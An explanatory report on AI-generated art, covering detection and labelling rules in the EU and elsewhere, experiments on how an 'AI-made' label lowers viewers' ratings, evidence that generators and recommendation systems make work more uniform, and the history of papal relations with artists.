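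Platforms mix these methods. Deezer uses its own detector to tag fully AI-generated songs and excludes them from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Its reasons are financial as well as artistic, since it found that up to 70% of the plays of AI-generated songs were fraudulent, with fake listeners used to collect royalties. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose when realistic material is synthetic. The music shop Bandcamp went further in January 2026 and banned music made entirely or in large part by AI, relying partly on user reports to find it. The public seems to want labels too, since 80% of the people in the Ipsos survey said that fully AI-generated music should have them.

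### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must label its output with a mark that software can read, and must give people a means of detecting it. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

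The marking duty covers fantasy landscapes as well as fake news photographs, but viewers have to look for the mark. The law requires a visible label only for deep fakes and for some texts about matters of public interest. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a deep fake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. A generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't qualify, nor does a generated cartoon of a historical event. A publisher can also sell a fantasy novel without telling readers that AI generated it.

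AI-generated music in the style of a particular artist counts as a deep fake under the guidelines. But if a work is evidently artistic, the person responsible only has to disclose its origin in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment. For a film, this might be a line in the credits. The Commission's test includes whether a work is what it is claimed to be in "its source or creation process", so the duty to disclose would probably apply if someone generated the picture of the bombed town for a professional exhibition and presented it as an eyewitness's painting. The same picture probably wouldn't need a label as decoration in a hotel lobby.

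Several gaps matter for art. The duty to label doesn't cover private people acting for purely personal reasons, even if they post a deep fake on social media. It also doesn't cover a gallery or website that only shows what somebody else generated, although the Commission encourages both to keep the marks. Nobody has to mark pictures from before August 2026. Printing a picture on canvas removes the signed record, and the watermark then helps only someone who thinks to photograph the canvas and check.

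The code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues explains how companies can comply with the law. Companies should normally mark pictures with both a signed record and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. They must also offer detection tools, usually for free. IPTC thinks C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description of a signed record. It also points out that no technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

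Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators. The European Commission (2026) doesn't list Midjourney or the music generators Suno and Udio among them. The law still binds these companies if they offer their generators in Europe, and they have to show another way that they comply.

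Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to a model published on its own. The European Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking, and users can still remove it. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger provisions on these models while the experts were still drafting the code. The final code lets developers of open-source models simply tell users in the documentation not to remove the signed data.

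China's rules, in force since September 2025, do more for the ordinary viewer. They require visible labels on many kinds of generated material, as well as hidden labels in the file, and platforms must check for the hidden ones. If a platform finds no label but sees other traces of AI, it must mark the work as suspected AI. California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound from generators with more than a million monthly users. Under the schedule the legislature set in 2025, developers had to start adding hidden marks and offering free detection tools in August 2026. From 2027, large platforms must show viewers the origin data they find, and from 2028, new cameras and phones must offer signed records.

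### Who can still tell

These rules work best on people who aren't trying to hide anything. Someone who makes a picture with a major company's generator and posts it unchanged will probably leave a mark that a platform could find. If the same picture is made on a home computer and the marks are removed, only a detector, of the methods here, could identify it, and a detector gives only a probability. So a platform can reduce unlabeled machine output, but it can't guarantee that any particular work is human.

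People who commission or exhibit art can tell human work from machine output much more easily, because they can ask how it was made. A competition can require sketches or original files before it awards a prize. The Vatican's culture department chose the artists for its Venice pavilion and could talk to them about how they worked, so it has little need for watermarks. Institutions like these can fairly easily enforce the distinction that Leo calls urgent, provided they decide beforehand how much machine help they will accept.

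It is hardest to enforce when the buyer and seller are strangers. If the survivor had painted her street herself, her neighbors might have seen her do it. An illustrator who sells pictures online under a pseudonym may have only the files to show, and a customer choosing between fifty cheap pictures is unlikely to ask for them.

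## Does knowing who made a work change how people see it?

If a customer choosing a cheap picture online asks who made it and learns that a machine did, they will probably like it a little less and think it is worth much less, even though the picture is the same. This is the label effect, which psychologists have measured many times.

Leo XIV claims that art and machine output differ first in what they are and only then in how they look. Experiments can't test the first difference, but they can show whether people's beliefs about who or what made a picture change how they experience it. If so, the two differences are less separate in practice than they sound.

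### One picture, two labels

In the standard experiment, researchers show everyone the same pictures and ask them to rate each one. They randomly label each picture "human-made" or "AI-made" for each participant, so across the whole group only the labels can explain a difference in ratings. Usually AI generated every picture, so the human labels are false, and the researchers admit this afterward.

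In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used paintings from a current generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They kept only those that people couldn't reliably tell apart from a human painting shown alongside. Then 65 people rated 40 of them in pairs, with one painting labeled as human-made and the other as AI-made. On a scale from 1 to 7, average liking was 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label. The same people preferred pictures of recognizable things to abstract ones by twice that margin.

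Researchers usually report such a gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Wang and colleagues found a d of about 0.42.

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) pooled the available experiments. An AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning, including creativity and profundity, and a small one on liking and emotion. It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as color, though only six studies measured this. The results varied so much that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed part of how people look at art. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the bias was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij also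 told Dolan that many of the experiments present AI as an independent artist, although artists mostly use it as a material. People might react less strongly to an accurate label for a work like Anna Ridler's tulips.

### Price and skill fall the most

Two sets of experiments show which judgments a label affects. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, had 149 people rate 30 generated pictures. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with a total of 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures. The table gives the advantage of the human label as d. The two teams calculated d differently, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column than across a row.

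| Judgment | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worth or price | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Skill | – | 0.48 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | – |
| Complexity | – | 0.36 |
| Color | – | 0.30 |
| Emotion | – | 0.27 |
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | – |
| Brightness | – | 0.21 |

In both columns, the label changes what people think a picture is worth much more than how much they like it.

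Some of the smaller effects may come from comparing works with different labels. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues divided 415 people into groups so that nobody saw pictures with both labels. People who saw only AI labels still gave lower ratings for price and skill than people who saw no labels, but the differences in color and complexity disappeared. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) similarly reports a preference for human art when 102 people had to choose between two works, but not reliably when 250 people rated works on a scale. The study treats the forced choice as the more sensitive test. Putting two works side by side may also make people care about a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

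In the second experiment by Horton and colleagues, telling people that AI had made every picture lowered their opinion of the pictures. Even so, 87% of these people counted the vast majority of the pictures as art.

Labeling some art as AI-made can also make human work seem more creative. In an experiment, Horton and colleagues showed 789 participants two paintings, one after the other. Participants found the second painting, labeled human-made, more creative if the first was labeled AI-made than if both were labeled human-made. Human artists might therefore benefit from the presence of AI-generated art, provided the works are labeled.

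### When nobody is told

When people aren't told who made a work, the preference for human work tends to disappear or even reverse. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed 127 people at an Australian university fifty pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI. People chose the AI-generated picture significantly more often than the human one (d = 0.48).

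The way the researchers chose the pictures probably favored the generated ones. For the human pictures, they used lesser-known works by famous painters, since viewers might have recognized the well-known ones. But for the generated pictures, they asked DALL·E 2 for a painting in the style of, say, Cézanne, and picked results that looked typical of him. Each picture was also only 200 pixels wide, which is too small to show much brushwork.

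The generated pictures that won most often were also the ones a separate group found easiest to identify as AI-made, so people weren't simply mistaking them for human ones. Something recognizable about them seems to have appealed to people.

The largest set of favorites chosen blind comes from Scott Alexander's online test of fifty pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of 9,152 people who had named a favorite. AI had made 55.6% of the favorites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures these people judged. This very small lead, too, depends on how the pictures were selected. The human works were well regarded, but people who make AI art had submitted the generated ones, and Alexander had screened them. In a third study, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) also found that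 people liked the AI images more, but noted that the comparison was with human works they had selected themselves.

A fair comparison of AI-generated and human pictures is hard to define, because random samples would include the attempts that AI users threw away and many drawings from school notebooks.

When people aren't told who made a picture, they tend to believe a person made the ones they love. Chen and colleagues found that people judged their own favorite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all fifty pictures. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% had an AI-made favorite, and four out of five of those with an AI-made favorite believed a human had made it.

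This could mean that people enjoy a picture more once they suspect a human made it, or that they take their own enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They also looked at an earlier experiment on poems. People told that a named poet had written a poem rated it 0.81 points higher, out of 7, than people told that an AI program had. When there was no label, people rated the poems they guessed were human 0.89 points higher than the others. The gap was therefore about as large when people guessed who wrote a poem as when a label told them, although the poets included Shakespeare, whose name presumably raised some of the labeled ratings.

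Anyone who takes being moved by a work as evidence that a human made it assumes that the spark shows in the work. Such reactions were a bad guide in Alexander's test, because participants' favorite pictures were slightly more likely than the others to be AI-made.

### Effort, minds, threat and loyalty

One explanation of the label effect is that quality is hard to judge, so people use the effort that went into a work as a clue, and an image generator takes only seconds. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review of the psychology, notes that people rate even human works more highly when they believe the artist spent longer on them.

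Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, tested the effect of effort by inventing an AI called SuperPainter, which supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Sixty students rated its pictures as more creative and refined than those of an "ordinary AI", but less so than pictures labelled as human-made. They didn't like SuperPainter's pictures any better than the ordinary AI's. Effort may therefore explain part of people's admiration for a picture, but not how much they like it. Even that is uncertain, because the students also read that SuperPainter had cost 500 million yuan to develop, and may have expected a better product.

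Another explanation is that people look for a mind behind a picture and, after reading an AI label, don't expect to find one. This should take some thought, so the effect should be weaker when people are rushed. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues showed paintings to one group for half a second while the viewers held a four-digit number in memory. Another group looked for at least five seconds and was told to reflect. The gap between the labels was 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective one. This fits the explanation well, but the reflective group was asked to consider the "intended creative meaning", which an AI label puts in doubt. People reflecting on color and composition might have shown a smaller gap.

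In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues showed one group every painting with a caption of about thirty words, drafted by GPT-4, that suggested what the painting might evoke without mentioning a maker. Another group saw the paintings without captions. The gap in ratings between the labels was 0.40 without captions and 0.12 with them, mainly because the captions raised the ratings of pictures with AI labels. Viewers apparently needed some help to find meaning in a picture when they believed nobody had intended any.

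A less flattering explanation is that machine creativity threatens people's sense of being special. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, in which an AI label made a work seem less creative and less awe-inspiring. In one experiment, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the whole difference came from participants who believed creativity is uniquely human. But a person can hold that belief without feeling threatened, as Leo presumably does.

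Zhang and colleagues tried to create the threat directly. They asked 120 students to choose between pictures by a company's employees and pictures by AI. Half read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and half that it might buy the AI to replace them. Those who read about replacement chose the AI pictures much less often (d = 1.26 for preference). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a sense of threat. But the students also had reason to think that choosing the AI could put an illustrator out of work, and loyalty to artists would produce the same result even if no one felt less special.

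Simple dislike of AI is an unlikely explanation. When Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate proposed uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, labels crediting AI rather than a person made no significant difference to the ratings. The students seem to have expected something from a painting that they didn't expect from a suggestion about resin.

### Familiarity and religion

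The effect may be shrinking. De Rooij found it weaker in younger people, and told Dolan that resistance to AI art might pass, as resistance to photography did. *Descriptive Statistics*, from a meta-analysis of how people respond to AI of all kinds, gives the average aversion as 0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 for those since 2020. But its latest studies date from 2023, and few of them were about art.

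Recent experiments on art give less reason to expect the effect to disappear. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants were 24 years old on average and looked at pictures from a current generator, yet the label still affected their responses. A difference between age groups wouldn't show that anyone has changed their mind, since today's students may become more attached to human art as they get older. Researchers would have to repeat an experiment with similar people over many years to see whether attitudes are changing.

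The traits that Bellaiche and colleagues report include age, empathy, openness and attitudes toward AI, but not religious belief. The closest is the belief that creativity is uniquely human, which an atheist can hold as firmly as a Catholic. It isn't clear whether religious belief would make people more or less accepting of AI art. In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to accept recommendations from AI, apparently because they were more aware of human fallibility, but that research was about recommendations rather than art.

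### Prejudice or perception?

Critics regard the label effect as a prejudice, because the picture is the same under any label. Van Hees and colleagues call it "explicit prejudice". On this view, it is like people preferring a wine when someone falsely tells them it is expensive, a finding Bellaiche and colleagues mention.

Defenders can point out that people also prefer an original painting to an identical forgery, a finding Bellaiche and colleagues mention, and few would call that preference a prejudice. Several philosophers of art have argued that a work's origin is part of what it is. If so, people who learn its origin learn something about the work and can reasonably change their opinion of it. The human labels in these experiments were usually false, but people who respond sensibly to false information are not showing prejudice.

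The standard experiment keeps the picture the same and changes only what people believe about its history. Whether the lower rating is a mistake depends on whether that history is part of the work, and the two sides disagree about that. Both views predict the same ratings, so the experiments can't show which is right.

For some judgments, it is fairly clear whether the label should matter. A label can't make a picture less colorful, so people who see duller colors after reading "AI-made" are wrong. Skill belongs to whoever made the picture, so it would be odd to ignore who that was when judging it. The dispute is over beauty, liking and profundity, and of these, the label had more than a small effect only on profundity in the 2023 experiments.

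The reason people mark down machine output also matters, but it can't settle the dispute. If they looked for someone's intention and found none, their reaction fits Leo's account. If they are reacting out of wounded pride, he can't use their reaction as evidence that something is missing. He could still be right, though, since people can believe a true thing for a bad reason.

AI models also show the label effect. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. The bias toward the human label was 13.7 percentage points among the people and 34.3 among the models. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed it from human culture during training. By Leo's account, these models can't recognize a human presence, so they can favor the human label without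 recognizing one. But they could have picked up either a reasonable habit or a prejudice from people, and the result doesn't show which.

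## Does AI make art more uniform?

Leo XIV also warned the artists that homogenization is a great danger, alongside censorship, because search engines return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want. This argument doesn't depend on what art is or who made it, and researchers can test part of it by measuring how similar pictures or stories are to one another.

He had made a similar point a year earlier, when he received people from the film world at the Vatican on 15 November 2025. In *Encounter with the World of Cinema*, Leo XIV (2025) said that the logic of algorithms tends to repeat what "works", while art "opens up what is possible". He had just urged institutions to help struggling cinemas, and he didn't mention AI. He was probably thinking of streaming services, and of studios that order more of what has already done well.

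In both speeches, he was criticizing more than image generators. He also called the artists' work a form of regeneration "when it resists homogenization", which implies that sometimes it doesn't.

### Recommendations

A recommendation system uses people's past choices to predict what each person will choose next. Suppose two equally good films open, and by luck 55 people watch the first and 45 watch the second. A streaming service then puts the first film at the top of its page, and 70% of the next 1,000 viewers watch it while the rest watch the second. The first film now has 755 viewers and the second has 345, so the service seems to have solid evidence that the first film appeals more to viewers.

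Something like this happens with real audiences. In 2006 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported an experiment in which 14,341 people could download songs by unknown bands. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits got bigger and the flops did worse, and different songs became hits in different groups. In 2020 Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users heard a narrower range of music when they followed recommendations than when they chose for themselves. People with narrow tastes may simply rely more on recommendations, but users who broadened their listening over time did so by relying on them less.

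### Common patterns

Image generators fill in whatever a prompt leaves open with patterns that were common in their training data, and many also sacrifice variety to follow the prompt more closely. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested how strong this tendency is. They had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture, had a second model describe it in at most 50 words, and used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this 100 times for each of 100 very different starting prompts, at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions.

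One of the 700 runs began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palace interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". Adding randomness didn't prevent this convergence.

The number 12 is less exact than it sounds, because the sorting method always produces groups, and some of these are broad. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have made storms and palaces more likely. When the researchers tried four generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. Few people work this way, and someone who wanted a picture of a prime minister would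 have stopped the loop when it reached the library.

Hintze blames the training pictures, saying in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that their common denominator is "what we take pictures of". People also drift toward the familiar. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings from person to person from memory, and the content gradually came to fit what they already expected.

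### Average taste

Leo's remark about repeating what works best describes the last stage of training, when developers adjust the generator using a scoring model trained on people's votes. Suppose every viewer gives a calm landscape 7 out of 10, while half give a harsh portrait 10 and the other half give it 3. The portrait averages 6.5, so the generator learns to make the landscape, even for people who would have loved the portrait.

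*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined the scoring model HPSv3. Its developers trained it only on pairs of pictures that raters clearly agreed about, so it learned nothing from cases where tastes differ. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, lower than the output of most modern generators.

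HPSv3 also tended to score unhappy faces lower than happy ones. The researchers used AI to make happy people in pictures look angry, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time. A version of the FLUX generator that other developers had tuned heavily to produce attractive images usually made neutral or even cheerful faces when the prompt specified sadness, anger or fear.

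This should worry Leo more than the lighthouses do, because he values *Guernica* for denouncing dehumanization, and a generator that makes its subjects look happier would be a poor tool for denouncing anything. A user who can't get a sad face is in much the same position as if sad faces were banned. Guo and colleagues call this "aesthetic authoritarianism", but that term is too strong as long as people can switch to another generator. Google's Nano Banana, for example, followed requests for ugly or unhappy pictures far better.

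*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss of variety. The researchers gave image generators 800 prompts naming different artistic styles and scored the range of styles in the results. FLUX scored 0.179. After tuning with a common scoring model, its score on the same prompts fell to 0.130 with one training method and 0.044 with another.

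### Models trained on other models' output

Uniformity could also build up from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 pictures, each in a different style, and makes 1,000 new ones, each in a style chosen at random. The chance that a particular style is never chosen is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, so about 630 styles remain. If the next model learns only from the new pictures, it can't recover the missing styles. About 470 remain after the second round and about 160 after the tenth.

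A model repeatedly trained on its own output can degrade, which researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model. By the ninth round of retraining, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Model collapse is much weaker if developers keep the original training data. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they retained 10% of it, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that adding new output to the old data, instead of replacing the old data with it, avoids collapse. Since several developers filter AI-generated pictures out of their training data, model collapse is better regarded as a risk than as an explanation of how pictures look today.

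### When people work with AI

These mechanisms matter less if people correct for them. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early test, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people each to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

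Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another. Similarity rose by less than one point on a 100-point scale, though scores for the unaided stories spanned only about eight points.

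Later experiments mostly agree. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, but it could pool only six results. Most of the evidence concerns text, as *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) points out.

For pictures, the best evidence comes from online art platforms. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 artists, about 5,800 of whom were known to have started using AI. Compared with the other artists, the AI users posted more pictures, and within six months viewers were marking their pictures as favorites 3% of the time instead of 2%. But on average their subjects became more alike, although their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. Even their most unusual styles became less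 unusual.

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) looked more closely at the subjects of pictures, using 27 months of work by 31,076 artists. They turned each picture's subject into a point, with similar subjects close together, and drew a boundary around all the points. A picture on the boundary shows something unlike what others have posted. AI users produced about 2.2% more of these pictures than comparable artists, but would have produced about 2.1% fewer if they had posted the same number of pictures overall. So AI made the average picture less original but widened the range of subjects because its users posted more pictures.

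More people also helped widen the range of subjects. Before AI, the top tenth of the artists who later used it made nearly 35% of that group's boundary pictures. By late 2023, the top tenth's share was about 23%. However, the artists were mostly hobbyists, and a picture with an unusual subject isn't necessarily good.

*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analyzes 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a website where users spend a day using AI to rework one starting picture and then one another's versions. Users made smaller changes as the day went on. The share of close-up portraits of women rose by about three percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by five. Users were less likely to rework more detailed pictures. The researchers can't tell how much of these trends came from the AI models and how much from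 users' choices of which pictures to rework.

### Restoring variety

Some of the lost variety can be recovered. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that earlier experiments gave people too little reason to be different and too little chance to revise. When people could keep working with the AI, they gradually moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the diversity. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), giving the AI several personas also helped, although the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

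Developers can also change the training. Chen and colleagues noticed that their scoring model overrated glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered those scores. They built an automatic correction on the same principle. Tuning FLUX with the corrected scores raised its style score to 0.253, higher than the original model's.

Another solution is to replace average taste with individual taste. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a system that uses 70,000 personal ratings to predict what a particular user will like. If it works, different people's pictures should become less alike. But it would give each person what they already want, which was Leo's other complaint about search engines. A culture could then be extremely varied without anyone in it encountering anything unexpected.

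Measures of similarity also don't capture the flattening that Leo warned of in the Italian text, because pictures could all look different and still be shallow. Leo's claim that art works by inquiry is about depth, and none of these experiments tested it.

### The machine or the market?

Commercial culture was often uniform before AI. In the 1940s the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno complained that film, radio and magazines made everything alike. Joan Serrà and colleagues (2012) analyzed 464,411 recordings of popular music from 1955 to 2010 and found that the range of sounds had narrowed. But Matthias Mauch and colleagues (2015) found no steady decline in the variety of American hits between 1960 and 2010, so the trend isn't certain.

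Artists have matched a painting to average preferences without an algorithm. In 1993, Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned a poll of 1,001 Americans about what they liked in a painting. As a joke about giving people what they want, they then painted the result, a bluish landscape with a lake, some deer and George Washington. People in most of the other countries they polled wanted nearly the same landscape.

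The evidence supports Leo's claim that works made with AI tend to be more alike, most clearly in the style of pictures. It doesn't support the stronger claim that algorithms can only repeat what exists, since artists who used AI covered a wider range of subjects as a group.

Part of the cause is technical, because any generator that learns from existing pictures will make common things more easily than rare ones. But much also depends on what developers reward. In the FLUX results, the same starting model ended with a style score of either 0.044 or 0.253, depending on what was rewarded. A company that sells one generator to millions of people has a commercial reason to aim for average taste, as a studio does with an expensive film. On the art platform, the range of subjects began to widen only after the release of a version of Stable Diffusion that users could modify, not after the arrival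 of Midjourney, which they couldn't. Other improvements came at about the same time, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that variety depends partly on who controls the tool. Leo blamed "technology and consumerism" together, which fits these findings better than blaming AI alone.

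## Why does the Church say it needs artists?

Leo XIV's proposal to renew an alliance with artists repeated an offer Paul VI made in 1964, after decades in which popes had mostly disliked modern art and its artists had mostly ignored them. The Church's reasons for the offer have changed considerably since then, and the latest is to protect what is human from machines.

### The quarrel over modern art

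Popes were once among the leading art patrons in Europe, and several employed Michelangelo. By the late nineteenth century, ambitious painters worked mainly for dealers, collectors and public exhibitions, while parishes bought plaster statues of saints and imitations of older styles.

Popes tended to blame the artists. In October 1932 Pius XI opened a new picture gallery at the Vatican by attacking "so-called modern art", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Modern Art* (1932). He said its supposed search for something new only revealed an unwillingness to learn, and that he wanted it kept out of churches. In 1947 Pius XII allowed modern art a part in worship but condemned recent works that seemed "a distortion and perversion of true art", as quoted in The Catholic Thing's *The art of faith* (2010).

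The best-known dispute was over a crucifix. Marie-Alain Couturier, a French Dominican friar, was gathering works by leading modern artists, including Matisse, Chagall and Braque, for a new church at Assy in the Alps. He didn't require the artists to be Catholic, but Germaine Richier, whom he commissioned to make the crucifix, was. In *A Man of Sorrows*, Koestlé-Cate describes her bronze Christ as desiccated, lacerated and almost without features. Its body merges with the cross like part of a knotted branch. Some Catholics thought it blasphemous. According to the French Ministry of Culture's *Christ on the Cross by Germaine Richier on loan*, the local bishop had it removed on 1 April 1951. It went back to the church in 1969, ten years after Richier's death.

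A year after the removal, the Holy Office, the Vatican department that then supervised doctrine, issued *On Sacred Art* (1952), an instruction to the world's bishops. *Time* magazine reported that the department condemned "corrupt and errant forms of sacred art" and dismissed the argument that sacred art has to adapt to the present. The department also deplored stereotyped religious art, but Vatican spokesmen admitted that modern artists were the main target. Archbishop Celso Costantini complained of "a Babel of art", after the biblical tower whose builders could no longer understand one another.

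### The homily of 1964

Paul VI had been pope for less than a year when he preached to a crowd of Italian painters, writers, musicians and actors in the Sistine Chapel on 7 May 1964. In *«Messa degli Artisti» nella Cappella Sistina*, Paul VI (1964) first tried to put them at ease, since artists had perhaps never before come to see a pope as a group, and then told them why he needed them.

In Paul VI's account, artists do part of the Church's own work. A priest's job is to preach and to make the world of God understandable and even moving, and artists are masters at turning that invisible world into something people can grasp. A teacher of logic or mathematics also makes difficult things clear, but Paul VI thought artists could do so while keeping the sense of mystery, because they convey through feeling what people could not reach by thought alone. Without their help, he said, the Church's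 ministry would stammer, and priests would have to become artists themselves.

Leo quoted this part of the homily but left out the rest, in which Paul VI described how the friendship had gone wrong and blamed both sides.

In 1964 he accused the artists first. They had gone off "to drink at other fountains", which he granted was legitimate, and had separated art from life. Their language had become a Babel. "We don't know what you are saying," he told them, adding that often they didn't know either. Leo makes a very similar complaint about AI systems, that they don't understand what they produce. He also uses the image of Babel, but Spadaro explains in *To Dwell in Possibility* (Spadaro and Jacobson, 2026) that the encyclical's "Babel syndrome" is a fault of the technology industry, which translates everything into data and profit.

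Paul VI's confession of the Church's faults was longer and more specific than his complaint. He said the Church had made imitation the first rule for artists, whose gift was to create, and had told them to keep to its style, its tradition and its chosen masters, with no alternative. "We have sometimes put a cloak of lead on you," he said, and asked them to forgive it. The Church had also abandoned them and had not explained the mysteries it wanted them to depict. Worst of all, it had turned to substitutes, including "oleografia", cheap color prints made to look like oil paintings. He offered the Church's poverty as an excuse but admitted that art, beauty and worship had all suffered.

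Paul VI came closest to discussing machine-made pictures in his remark about oleographs. A parish can now generate a picture of its patron saint for almost nothing, and the result may well make the saint's life clear to a child. So the need Paul VI described, for someone to make the invisible intelligible, doesn't by itself rule out a machine. But he also listed what religious art requires of its maker: instruction in the faith, technical training, and sincerity, a voice drawn "from the depths of the soul". An image generator could supply the technique, but it could not supply the sincerity if Leo is right that it has no inner life.

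The terms of the peace somewhat favored the Church. Paul VI promised artists a "free and powerful" song within the purposes of worship, and in return they would come to the Church for their themes and even their inspiration. He said the Church had already signed the pact and was waiting for the artists to countersign it. The pact was the Second Vatican Council's 1963 constitution on the liturgy, on which no artists had voted. It gave contemporary art free scope in churches if it showed due reverence, and required bishops to remove works that offended faith or morals.

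### Beauty, prophecy and the poor

On 8 December 1965, as the Council closed, Paul VI spoke to artists again in its name. In *Address of Pope Paul VI to Artists*, Paul VI (1965) went beyond the needs of preachers and argued that the world needs beauty "in order not to sink into despair". He called artists "the guardians of beauty" and asked them not to let "an alliance as fruitful as this" be broken. He also hoped to free them from "strange or unbecoming expressions", which suggests that he had not entirely given up the restrictions he had called a cloak of lead.

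Paul VI's collection of modern art for the Vatican Museums went further than either speech. His secretary, Pasquale Macchi, spent nine years approaching artists, heirs and collectors, and gathered about 900 works without using any Vatican money, according to the Vatican Museums' *La Collezione d'Arte Moderna e Contemporanea dei Musei Vaticani*. The museum hung 542 of them, by 260 artists, near the Sistine Chapel, and the collection now has about 9,000 works. Most of the artists in the original display had not been working for the Church. The museum chose works whose religious subject or intention the artist had freely conceived, so Paul VI excluded works made for use in worship.

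At the opening of the Collection of Religious Art on 23 June 1973, Paul VI asked whether the Church had only museums, "superb and magnificent cemeteries" of old art (*Discorso di Paolo VI in occasione dell'inaugurazione della Collezione di Arte Religiosa*, 1973). He conceded that modern artists look for their subjects more inside themselves than outside, but said this often made their work deeply human. He said the Church was obliged to know this work because people could read in it the soul of the artist and of the age. In 1964 he had described artists as translators who carried the Church's message to the public, but by 1973 he thought the Church could also learn from them.

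In 1985, John Paul II told artists in Brussels that their search brought them gropingly nearer to God, and in 1999 he wrote a letter to artists. About 250 artists came to the Sistine Chapel on 21 November 2009 at Benedict XVI's invitation, but the stated reason for that meeting was that the alliance between faith and the arts "has been broken", as quoted in Catholic Online's *Meeting Called Between the Pope and Artists*.

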